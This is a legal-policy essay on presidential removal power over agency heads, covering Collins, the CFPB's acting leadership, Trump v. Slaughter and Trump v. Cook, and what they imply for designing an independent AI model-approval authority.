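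A challenger can still win if the removal clause itself caused harm. Alito gave two examples: a President who tried to fire the director but lost in a lower court, and a President who publicly said he would fire the director if the statute allowed it. Such harm has been hard to prove. Trump wrote in a 2021 letter that he would have fired the director he inherited from Obama, but an appeals court still ruled against the shareholders.

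Under *Collins*, a ruling against the removal clause would probably leave past AI approval decisions in place. To overturn a refusal on that ground, a developer would need evidence that the President wanted to dismiss the administrator and that the dismissal would have changed the result.

### Eight heads in fifteen years

| Head | In office | Status | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Cordray | January 2012 to November 2017 | Recess appointment, then Senate confirmation | Resigned |
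| Mick Mulvaney | November 2017 to December 2018 | Acting | Successor took office |
| Kathy Kraninger | December 2018 to January 2021 | Confirmed | Resigned at Biden's request |
| Dave Uejio | January to October 2021 | Acting | Successor took office |
| Rohit Chopra | October 2021 to February 2025 | Confirmed | Trump fired him |
| Scott Bessent | February 2025 | Acting | Trump replaced him within days |
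| Russell Vought | February 2025 to August 2026 | Acting | Reached the legal time limit |
| Mark Paoletta | From August 2026 | Acting | |

None of the three confirmed directors served a full five years after confirmation. Cordray left voluntarily before *Seila Law*. Biden asked Kraninger to resign on his first day in office, and she left the same day. Her term was due to run until December 2023, so with the removal clause intact she could have stayed for almost three years of his presidency. Biden then chose Uejio, a CFPB official, to run the bureau until the Senate confirmed Chopra, an FTC commissioner.

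Biden used the new power at other agencies too. He removed the FHFA's director within hours of the ruling in *Collins*, and in July 2021 he fired the head of the Social Security Administration, whose statute had a similar removal protection.

### The dismissal of February 2025

Trump fired Chopra on 1 February 2025, less than two weeks after taking office and with about twenty months left in Chopra's term. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, ran the bureau for a few days before Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, took over. In 2017, Trump had also put his sitting budget director, Mulvaney, in charge of the bureau.

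Vought stopped most of the bureau's work within days. *CFPB Injunction Vacated by DC Circuit in Layoffs Dispute*, published by Today's General Counsel, lists his decisions to suspend funding requests, halt supervision and examinations, and temporarily close the headquarters. He needed no vote, and the bureau had no other member who could object on the record.

Vought then led the bureau for almost eighteen months without Senate confirmation as its director. The Vacancies Act normally limits acting service to 210 days, or 300 when the vacancy arises around the start of a new presidency, but a nomination extends the limit. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, one of Vought's aides at the budget office, who had no background in consumer protection. A CFPB spokesperson told reporters the nomination was a "technical" manoeuvre to keep Vought in place, according to the Washington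 Examiner's *Trump taps new CFPB nominee as Vought aims to ax agency* (2025).

The Senate returned the nomination on 3 January 2026 without acting on it. That gave Vought another 210 days as acting director, until 1 August, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach nomination to be CFPB director back to president* (2026) explains. The Act extends acting service only for a first and a second nomination, and Levenbach was the second nominee. Trump's nomination of a third, the former CFPB official Brian Johnson, in June 2026 therefore did not give Vought more time. But Vought's successor was his own deputy, Paoletta, who was also the budget office's general counsel.

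The Senate Banking Committee advanced Brian Johnson's nomination on 17 September in a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). By then, acting heads had run the bureau for more than nineteen months.

### The fight over money

The Supreme Court had upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, rejecting lenders' argument that it violated the constitutional rule that the government may spend money only under appropriations made by law. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a law satisfies this rule if it identifies a source of public money and authorises spending for stated purposes. Congress does not have to vote the money every year. That part of the ruling should still help anyone who wants to fund an AI approval authority from fees or a standing source.

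However, the arrangement had a weakness unrelated to the Constitution, because the bureau receives money only when its director requests it. Mulvaney had already requested nothing for one quarter in 2018 and used the bureau's reserves instead. Vought went further. In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Fed had no "combined earnings" for the bureau to draw on, because they read "earnings" as profits and the Fed had been making losses since 2022. The administration told a court that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026, and Vought said he expected it to close within two or three months, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach to head CFPB* (2025).

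A federal judge rejected the argument on 30 December and ruled that the bureau must stay funded. Ten days later Vought requested $145 million, which the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, says was enough to keep the bureau open through March.

Congress had meanwhile cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's operating expenses in a July 2025 law, and Banking Dive reports that CFPB leaders later cited the lower limit to justify cutting staff. Funding outside appropriations spares an agency the yearly budget negotiation, but a hostile majority in Congress can still change the formula once. It also does not protect the agency from a head who does not want the money. A statute could address this last problem by making the transfer automatic or by letting the authority keep the fees developers pay.

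### The fight over staff

The CFPB employees' union sued in February 2025. In March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson halted the shutdown, warning that the administration would probably destroy the agency before she could rule on the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*. An appeals court narrowed her order, and the bureau's leaders quickly tried to lay off most of the workforce. Jackson blocked the dismissal of 1,483 employees. In August, a panel of the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the administration, but the full court agreed to rehear the case.

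By March 2026 the bureau's leaders had a smaller plan to cut staff from 1,174 to 556. In June the full appeals court refused to let them carry it out immediately, Orrick InfoBytes reported in *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). In July both sides agreed to pause part of the dispute until 60 days after Johnson's confirmation or 3 January 2027, whichever came first.

The litigation kept the bureau in existence, but its work still shrank. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau has opened one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of the staff, 679 people, left between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures, which the court orders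 could not prevent.

Some of this is ordinary policy change. A President may prefer lighter regulation, and CFPB leaders told GAO that they wanted to reduce burdens on business and respect the limits of their legal authority. Vought went further in July 2026, telling senators he had found a "weaponized" and "out-of-control" agency (Vought (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*). The bureau's inspector general later found that actions under Chopra had followed the applicable procedures, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026). That summary is partisan, but a Republican had requested the inspector general's report. The attempt to close the bureau is much harder to defend as policy, because Congress created the bureau by law and had not repealed that law.

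### What one dismissal can change

Trump dismissed leaders of both the FTC and the CFPB in early 2025. At the FTC, he had to fire two people to remove the opposition, and the remaining Republicans still had to vote. At the CFPB, the director's five-year term made no practical difference, because Trump had to fire only one person and could then give all the bureau's powers to a White House official without waiting for the Senate.

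The same speed helps a President who wants to rebuild an agency. A new director can restart examinations on the first day, while a new President might wait years for a majority on a commission. But some losses are lasting. Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) reported that by August 2025 the bureau had dismissed 16 of its 34 enforcement actions with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. Experienced staff who have left may not return either. An AI approval authority would have similar trouble rehiring model testers who had moved to the developers, which can pay them far more.

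When the CFPB stopped examining lenders, they were largely free to carry on because they do not need its permission to operate. If AI developers needed approval before every release, a stop-work order at the authority that grants it would block their products and give them a strong reason to get the authority running again. But if releases were approved automatically when the authority did not respond, a new head could end oversight by telling staff to stop work.

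Where the law requires a decision, an acting head can still approve everything. Congress could make this harder by specifying who takes over when the administrator leaves, such as a senior career official, and by barring anyone with a White House job from serving as acting head. It would have to state explicitly that this rule replaces the Vacancies Act. Dodd-Frank makes the deputy director acting head when the director is absent or unavailable, and Cordray's deputy claimed the job under that provision in 2017. A judge refused to block Mulvaney, the President's choice, reasoning that Congress had not clearly taken away the President's power to choose someone else.

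## The 2025 firings and Trump v. Slaughter

*Seila Law* left removal protection for multi-member commissions in place, and in early 2025 *Humphrey's Executor* still supported it. Trump fired many commissioners anyway. The Congressional Research Service reports that he dismissed dozens of officials covered by removal-protection clauses, and that members of at least eight agencies sued.

### The dismissals and Executive Order 14215

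Four agencies gave rise to the main court cases.

| Agency | Members Trump fired | When | Supreme Court stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | Gwynne Wilcox | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Cathy Harris | February 2025 | May 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Three Democratic appointees | May 2025 | July 2025 |

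The labor board rules on disputes between employers, workers and unions. The merit board hears appeals from federal employees whose agencies have fired or disciplined them. Trump also fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. He told Slaughter and Bedoya only that keeping them on did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, so the courts had little to decide except whether Congress could forbid such a dismissal.

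On 18 February 2025, a month before the FTC firings, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which gave the White House more control over independent agencies without firing anyone. Since 1981, Presidents have required ordinary agencies to send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews the rules' costs and benefits. A 1993 order exempted independent agencies from this review. The Justice Department's *Extending Regulatory Review Under Executive Order 12866 to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2019) concluded that the President could end the exemption, and the 2025 order ended it.

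*Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), published in the Federal Register, covers much more than rulemaking. The White House budget director sets performance standards for agency heads and may stop an agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows it. Chairs must consult the White House regularly, clear their strategic plans with the budget office and create a post for a White House liaison. No employee may advance a legal interpretation in a regulation or in court that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks.

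An AI approval authority would come under this order, or a successor to it, whether it had one head or five. The White House would review its general testing rules but probably not its decision on a particular model, because the review process covers only rules. Other parts of the order could affect individual decisions. For example, the budget office might withhold money for one kind of test, or the Attorney General might interpret "substantially changing" a model so narrowly that most updates needed no approval. After *Slaughter*, a President who fires a commissioner for ignoring the order no longer has to argue that this was neglect of duty.

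### Reinstatements and stays

District judges ordered the government to reinstate Wilcox and Harris in March 2025 because the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* still bound them. On 28 March, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to let the dismissals go ahead. This was the first appeals ruling of Trump's second term on firings at multi-member boards (Michigan Public, 2025). The full appeals court then sided with the officials because the Supreme Court had repeatedly left the precedent in place. The government asked the Supreme Court for a stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal.

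The justices granted it in May in *Trump v. Wilcox*. In an unsigned order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court's FTC reinstatement sets up likely Supreme Court clash*, they said the government was likely to show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power". They left open whether an exception might still cover the boards. They thought the government risked more from a dismissed officer who kept exercising executive power than a wrongly dismissed officer risked from being temporarily unable to do the job. They also wanted to avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating the same people.

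This comparison favours the President in almost any removal case. It includes the officer's interest in doing the job but leaves out Congress's reason for protecting the job, which was to have someone in it whom the President could not replace at will. Kagan objected in dissent that the Court was using its emergency docket to revise existing law.

In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court allowed the firings at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It saw no relevant difference between the case and *Wilcox*. It also told lower courts that its interim orders should guide them in similar cases, though they do not settle the law.

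The FTC case was harder for the government because *Humphrey's Executor* was about the FTC itself. A district judge reinstated Slaughter on 17 July; Bedoya had formally resigned by then. On 2 September the appeals court refused a stay, finding that the government had "no prospect of success" while the precedent stood. Roberts paused the reinstatement six days later. On 22 September the full Court granted a stay and took the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish.

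Slaughter therefore stayed out of office for the nine months before the ruling, and would have missed every vote in that time even if she had won. Meanwhile, on 5 December, an appeals panel upheld the dismissals of Wilcox and Harris, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The Supreme Court heard Slaughter's case three days later.

### The argument for presidential control

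The Constitution does not mention the President's power to dismiss officials. Roberts, writing for six justices, derived it from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a single President and requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. One person cannot execute every law, so the President needs officers to help. If those officers could use the President's power against the President's wishes, several people would in effect share control of the executive. The framers had seen that arrangement in the states, where most governors could act only with the consent of a council, and they rejected it. Roberts concluded that the President must be able to remove such officers at will.

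He found support in what lawyers call the Decision of 1789. That year the First Congress was creating the department of foreign affairs, and the House debated how its head could be removed. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, since it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could choose any method it liked. James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" it. The draft bill described the secretary as removable by the President. Madison's side had this wording deleted because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The final law instead specified who would keep the department's papers "whenever" the President removed the secretary.

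Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, relied heavily on this episode in *Myers v. United States*, the 1926 postmaster case. He argued that every branch of government had accepted the decision for 74 years. Congress departed from the decision after the Civil War, during its fight with President Andrew Johnson, by requiring the Senate's consent for most dismissals, but it repealed that law in 1887. Roberts treats *Myers* as the general rule and *Humphrey's Executor* as a departure from it.

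The majority and the dissent disagree about how later cases treated *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent. In *Morrison v. Olson*, the 1988 case about the independent counsel, the Court said that the validity of a removal restriction could not depend on labels such as "quasi-judicial". It asked instead whether the restriction kept the President from performing constitutional duties. Roberts reads this as a sign that the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* had collapsed. Sotomayor sees *Morrison* as extending the precedent to a new kind of officer, and she notes that it rejected some of the broad language in *Myers*.

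*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss the commissioners only for cause too. It struck down the board members' protection because two layers of protection gave the President too little control over the board. Roberts cites the case for its restatement of the rule in *Myers*. Sotomayor replies that the decision left the commissioners' protection in place, and that this was the layer most like the FTC's.

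In *Slaughter*, Roberts said the only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that survived was the observation that an agency with no executive power at all may fall outside the President's removal power. "If anything more is left," he wrote, "we overrule it." He gave the Court's usual reasons for abandoning a precedent, including poor reasoning and conflict with later cases, and added that judges could not agree on which agencies *Humphrey's Executor* protected. Some thought it covered every multi-member agency, while others limited it to agencies with party balance or with little executive power.

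### Three executive powers

The U.S. Supreme Court then applied the rule to the FTC, which enforces about 80 statutes, and identified three powers as executive.

The first is making rules with the force of law. The FTC decides, for instance, how websites must get parents' consent before collecting children's data. The second is enforcing the law through the agency's own hearings, which can produce a binding order, backed by penalties, before any court has considered the case. The third is suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. In September 2025 the FTC obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon this way.

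An AI approval authority would probably need all three. It would write rules about which tests a frontier model must pass, decide whether each model had passed, and sue developers that released models without permission. Congress could move the lawsuits to the Justice Department, but this would not save a removal clause, because an authority that blocked a company's product would still be executing the law against a private party.

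### What the Court left open

Roberts called the FTC an easy case and declined to define the limits of executive power. He mentioned several kinds of bodies that the ruling might not cover, in a passage that Thomas did not join.

The Court suggested in 1976 that the work of bodies that only investigate and inform can count as helping Congress to legislate, and Roberts confirmed that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. An institute that tested frontier models and reported the results to Congress might therefore keep removal protection for its leaders, as long as it could not block a release. Its case would be strongest if developers submitted models voluntarily. If it could compel them to hand models over, a court might well decide it was executing the law against private parties.

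Another possible exception covers functions that the government has traditionally handled outside the executive branch. The Court's example is the Federal Reserve, the subject of *Trump v. Cook*. AI approvals have no comparable history.

The Court also left aside tribunals such as the Tax Court, whose judges decide cases without the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Slaughter, suggests in The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* that Congress could still protect members of an agency from removal if the agency only decides cases. Such an agency would have to give up making rules and imposing binding penalties, and either the affected company or someone who answers to the President would have to take its orders to court. He also suggests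 that each President should be able to appoint a majority from their own party by the first midterm elections.

Even this proposal would not protect the officials who approve AI models from removal. Estreicher puts the review and approval of mergers among the powers that must stay under the President, and approving a model is much the same kind of act. A separate tribunal that heard developers' appeals against refusals would have a better chance of being protected. It might protect a developer from a vindictive refusal, but it would do nothing about an approval the White House had forced through, because the approved developer would have no reason to appeal.

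Roberts did not directly address inferior officers or civil servants. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. Sotomayor doubts that the majority's logic stops at principal officers, because the opinion quotes Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs down to the lowest officers. At the hearing, the government did not deny that its own reasoning extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants.

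### Keeping the agency and taking back its powers

Sotomayor argued that Congress would never have created many of these agencies if they could not be independent. Roberts replied in footnote 3 of the opinion that this point matters, if at all, only to severability. The Court had struck only the removal clause in *Free Enterprise Fund*, and it later did the same in *Seila Law* with Kagan's and Sotomayor's support. Roberts wrote that if the dissenters now thought Congress would have preferred no agency to one under the President's control, they could argue so in a case that raised the question.

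The footnote suggests that the Court would do the same again, though it does not formally settle what happens to the FTC or any other commission. Sotomayor suggested that if the FTC had gained too much power since 1935, the Court could instead strike the extra powers and keep the removal protection. In 2021 the Court had fixed a defect in the appointment of patent judges by changing their powers.

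Congress could try to reverse the usual outcome with a new statute under which the authority's approval power lapses if a court strikes down the removal clause. This would be risky because any developer that wanted to escape regulation would have a strong reason to challenge the clause, and after *Slaughter* it would very probably win.

Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the power the ruling gives the President. Congress gave independent agencies broad authority to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it trusted that the President would not control them, but now he does. Gorsuch worried about the combined effect, since a company that is out of favour might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third.

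Gorsuch thought Congress would struggle to take back the powers it had given away. Simple majorities were enough to give them away, but a President who wants to keep them can veto a repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress can still use its control of spending to influence the President. Gorsuch put more hope in the courts, which could enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress may delegate and require clear statutory authority for an agency's most far-reaching decisions. No other justice joined his opinion.

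Gorsuch's point about vetoes matters for an AI statute because the first version of the law may be very hard to narrow later. An expiry date would help, since the authority's powers would end unless Congress and the President renewed them. Precise criteria would also help. A statute that let the authority refuse any model it considered "unsafe" would give a President much more room to punish a developer than one that listed the dangerous capabilities to test for. The vaguer statute would also be easier to challenge in court on the grounds Gorsuch describes.

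### The argument against, and how the two compare

Sotomayor, writing for three justices, began by arguing that precedent should have decided the case, because a unanimous Court had already upheld the same clause of the same statute. Congress first used that wording in 1887 for the railway regulator, and more than a dozen Presidents had since accepted agencies built on that model.

She also challenged the majority's reading of the Constitution, whose only explicit provision on removal is impeachment, a power of Congress. Congress also creates the offices and sets their terms, and the President can fill the senior ones only with the Senate's consent. In England, Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss even high officials, so "executive power" in 1787 need not have included an unlimited right to fire. The Constitution also requires the President to faithfully execute the laws,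 and she saw no reason to turn that duty into a power to override a statute.

The dissent has the stronger argument about the Decision of 1789. The House was debating whether the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an officer, and no version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit the reasons for a dismissal. Sotomayor cites Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar broadly sympathetic to presidential power, who reached the same conclusion in 2006. Roberts replies that Congress cannot limit a power that comes straight from the Constitution, just as it cannot limit pardons. That may be right, and Madison apparently believed it, but Roberts is inferring it from a vote on a different question.

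Congress's later practice supports the majority more. Sotomayor's best early example is the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. Two of its five members were the Vice President and the Chief Justice, whom the President could not dismiss from those offices, but the other three were cabinet secretaries who served at the President's pleasure. Congress did not write a removal clause like the FTC's until almost a century later. Roberts also has the stronger argument about what *Humphrey's Executor* meant. The 1935 Court had assumed that the FTC exercised no executive power, and by 2026 neither Slaughter nor the dissenters defended that assumption.

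Sotomayor is more convincing about reliance, meaning how far people have arranged their affairs around an old ruling. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the labor board, expressly to follow that decision. Roberts answered that Congress had relied on the precedent to take power for itself, and that no branch can acquire another's power by holding it for long enough. His answer ignores that Presidents signed these laws. It is also hard to reconcile with severing the removal protections, which gives the President control of powers that Congress had deliberately given to someone else. A new AI approval authority could not use the reliance argument, because Congress would be creating it with full knowledge of Slaughter.

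The majority's main practical argument is accountability to voters. Sotomayor agrees that accountability is valuable but argues that the Constitution also protects stability and impartial treatment. She adds that Presidents already had a good deal of control over commissions. The FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next.

That last point weakens her case a little, since an agency that already follows elections has less independence to lose. But the clause still protected a commissioner who refused the President in a particular matter, and Roberts's argument is weakest in such cases. Voters can judge a President who openly relaxes AI testing, but they are much less able to judge one who privately threatens a commissioner over a single model, because if the commissioner gives in, the public record shows only an ordinary approval.

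### Reactions

Trump called the ruling a "BIG WIN", according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump's power over the federal bureaucracy*. Slaughter said it expanded executive power at the expense of Congress, which designed the agencies to work for "the people and not the powerful". Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, was struck by how broadly Roberts wrote about the President's "subordinates" without mentioning the laws that protect ordinary federal workers. Kettl (2026), in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power*, also expects the effects to spread far beyond the regulators.

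Berry (2026) welcomed the decision in *Supreme Court Ends the Ninety-Year Experiment of Independent Agencies*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had urged the Court to overrule the precedent. He argues that Presidents can no longer avoid responsibility for what these agencies do, and that any agency too powerful to be put under presidential control already had too much power. He notes that party-balance rules survive "for the time being" and expects most commissions to end up with three Republicans and two empty seats.

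If he is right, a party-balance rule will only stop the President from adding a fourth or fifth ally to an AI approval authority. It will not put any opposition members on the commission, and the limit matters little when three allies already form a majority. Leaving the other two seats vacant also removes the members most likely to publish a dissent.

### Rulings since June 2026

On 30 June, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's appeal, leaving in place the ruling that the President may fire members of the merit board at will. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the board has since stopped describing itself as independent, and that the administration has removed job protection from the lawyers who draft its decisions.

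The first court to consider inferior officers after *Slaughter* ruled against the government. Mary Comans was chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where she supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion. The administration fired her in February 2025 and argued that the Constitution made her removable at will. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff, of a federal district court in Virginia, held that *Perkins* was still good law. He doubted that Comans was an officer at all, but concluded that Congress could protect her from at-will removal either way.

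Baker and colleagues agree with the result. The President can now fire the principal officer, who can overrule an inferior officer, so protecting the inferior officer from removal does not take executive power away from the President. But they think Comans probably was an inferior officer, because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. In their view, the test is whether a statute or regulation gives someone significant authority to decide, and rank, staff numbers and budget are not decisive.

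Congress might therefore protect the head of an AI approval authority's testing laboratory from removal, instead of protecting its commissioners. The commissioners would appoint the laboratory head and could overrule that person. A President could then fire commissioners until the rest approved a model, but could not easily fire the person who had reported that it was dangerous. Testers whose reports were not binding would probably count as employees, so their protection might be safer if the Court overruled *Perkins*.

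The merit board disagrees with Nachmanoff. Its two remaining members ruled that the Constitution leaves them no authority over the dismissal of anyone an agency can characterise as an inferior officer. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that the full Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, agreed to consider the firing of two immigration judges whom the board had classed as inferior officers. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* said in August that the court would take up the case in the autumn. A ruling for the government would make it much harder to protect the head of a testing laboratory, and *Perkins* would probably then come before the Supreme Court.

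## The Federal Reserve and the exception for central banking

Since *Slaughter*, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the only agency whose senior officials the Supreme Court has clearly allowed Congress to protect from removal. The Court based this exception on the history of central banking. Little of that history would help an AI approval authority justify the same protection, even though the exception makes the Fed a tempting model.

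### The Board's protections

The Fed consists of twelve regional banks, which commercial banks own, and a Board of Governors, which supervises the system and regulates banks. The President nominates the Board's seven members, and the Senate confirms them. A separate committee sets monetary policy, mainly interest rates. The governors have seven of its twelve votes, and representatives of the regional banks have the other five.

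Governors of the Federal Reserve Board serve staggered fourteen-year terms. The President may remove a governor early "for cause", but the statute, unlike the FTC's, does not list the causes. Congress wrote this protection into the original 1913 law, dropped it by accident in 1933 and restored it in 1935. The Board also sets its own budget without asking Congress and can charge the regional Reserve Banks to pay for it.

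### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Biden appointed Lisa Cook, an economist, to the Board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describe how Trump tried to end it early. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the Board, Cook had taken out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and, two weeks later, a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia. Pulte alleged that she had claimed both properties as her main home, which can lower a borrower's interest rate.

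Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote online that "Cook must resign, now!!!" He sent her a dismissal letter on 25 August. No President had fired a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Cook denies the accusation and that nobody had charged her with a crime by mid-October 2026. It also reports that Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and that the Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the department's subpoenas, and it later dropped the case.

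Pulte had no protection from dismissal, because *Collins* had made the head of his agency removable at will. A President can therefore use officials he controls to build a case against a protected official. If Congress managed to protect one AI official, prosecutors or other regulators could put the same kind of pressure on that official.

Cook sued, and on 9 September a district judge ordered the Board to keep her in office. The judge thought that "cause" covered only conduct in office, and that the Constitution entitled Cook to notice and a hearing. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, and the Supreme Court left it in force while considering the government's request for a stay. Cook therefore stayed on the Board for the nine months that Slaughter spent out of office.

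### What the Court decided about removal

Because the case was before them on a stay application, the justices mainly had to ask whether the government was likely to win its appeal. They did not decide whether Trump may ultimately remove Cook, which depends partly on facts no court has established. The record did not include the mortgage documents. Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*.

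The government argued that the President alone decides what counts as cause. Roberts replied that Congress could have written the law that way but did not, so courts may review the decision.

The two sides also disagreed about what "cause" means. The government argued that it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a policy disagreement. Cook argued that it covered only ineligibility for the job and the failings that other statutes list, such as neglect of duty, so private conduct before she took office could not count. Roberts rejected both readings. He set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, but he did not fully define it. The main question is whether the alleged cause shows that the governor is unfit for office or the President just wants a "more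 congenial" replacement. Roberts reasoned that if any past misstep were enough for removal, governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

Cook's case could be decided either way under this test. Lying on a mortgage application, if she did, reflects on the honesty of someone who regulates banks. But the alleged conduct was private and came before her appointment, and Trump demanded her resignation before anyone had heard her side, which suggests he mostly wanted to fill her seat.

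Finally, the government argued that a court could not reinstate a governor during a lawsuit and could at most award back pay later. Roberts disagreed, because a President could otherwise keep a governor out for years without a good reason. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the only harm the government had identified was that Cook would exercise power against the President's wishes. In *Wilcox*, the Court had treated much the same harm as a reason to keep fired officials out.

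The majority then decided the application on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The Court had said in 1901 that an officer with a fixed term was entitled to both, and Roberts assumed that Congress knew this rule when it created the Fed. The President does not have to hold a trial, and an exchange of documents may be enough. But Cook should at least have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline.

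This right would probably not extend to the commissioners of an AI approval authority. Roberts limited it to officers who have removal protection as well as a term of years. Without that protection, he wrote, the term is only a maximum, and the officer can be removed at any time. If a court struck down the removal clause in an AI statute, the commissioners would very likely lose any implied right to notice too.

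The head of a testing laboratory might benefit more, if Congress can still protect inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Cook* clarifies that courts can sometimes keep other fired officials in office during a lawsuit. It also cites Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, whom the Supreme Court allowed to stay in her job while she challenged her removal. Staying in office during the lawsuit could matter as much to a laboratory head as winning it, since a dispute over one model may be irrelevant by the time a court gives its final judgment.

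### Since the ruling

Roberts noted that Trump was free to try again with proper notice, and by early August the administration was doing so, according to AP's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa* (2026). On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and scheduled a White House hearing for 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*, 2026). President Taft used the same name for a committee he convened before firing two members of a customs board, a precedent Roberts had mentioned in his opinion.

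The committee is supposed to advise whether there is cause to fire Cook. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said Cook would be at meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing. The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, an economist on the committee who has long advised Trump, said the hearing had moved to December. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reported that on 6 November the two sides asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit in the meantime.

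Cook has since refused to take part in the hearing, which is due on 14 December (24/7 Wall St., *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14*, 2026). Her lawyers said the committee was committed to a predetermined outcome (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

The Court did not require a neutral judge at this stage, so Trump could choose the committee and will make the decision himself. The process still slows him down and creates a record that a court can examine. If he fires Cook again, judges will have to apply the "substantial threshold" to the evidence. They may also have to decide what the existing injunction forbids. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in her dissent that it bars removal on "the grounds" in Trump's August letter, which would rule out firing Cook for mortgage fraud even after a fair hearing. The majority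 thought the injunction blocked only the dismissal in that letter.

Congress could avoid some of these disputes by writing a more precise law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could list the causes for removal or specify how a hearing must work. A law protecting the head of an AI testing laboratory could also state who hears the charges and whether conduct before the appointment can justify removal.

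### The First and Second Banks

The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the Fed's removal protection. Thomas challenged it in his dissent, and the majority relied on history to answer him.

The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted this because he feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin the bank's credit. Congress chartered the Second Bank on similar lines in 1816, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. The country then had no central bank during a series of financial panics, including one in 1907 that caused about 130 banks to fail. Roberts concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference. He accepted that the Fed is more powerful than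 the early banks but thought it followed the same principle.

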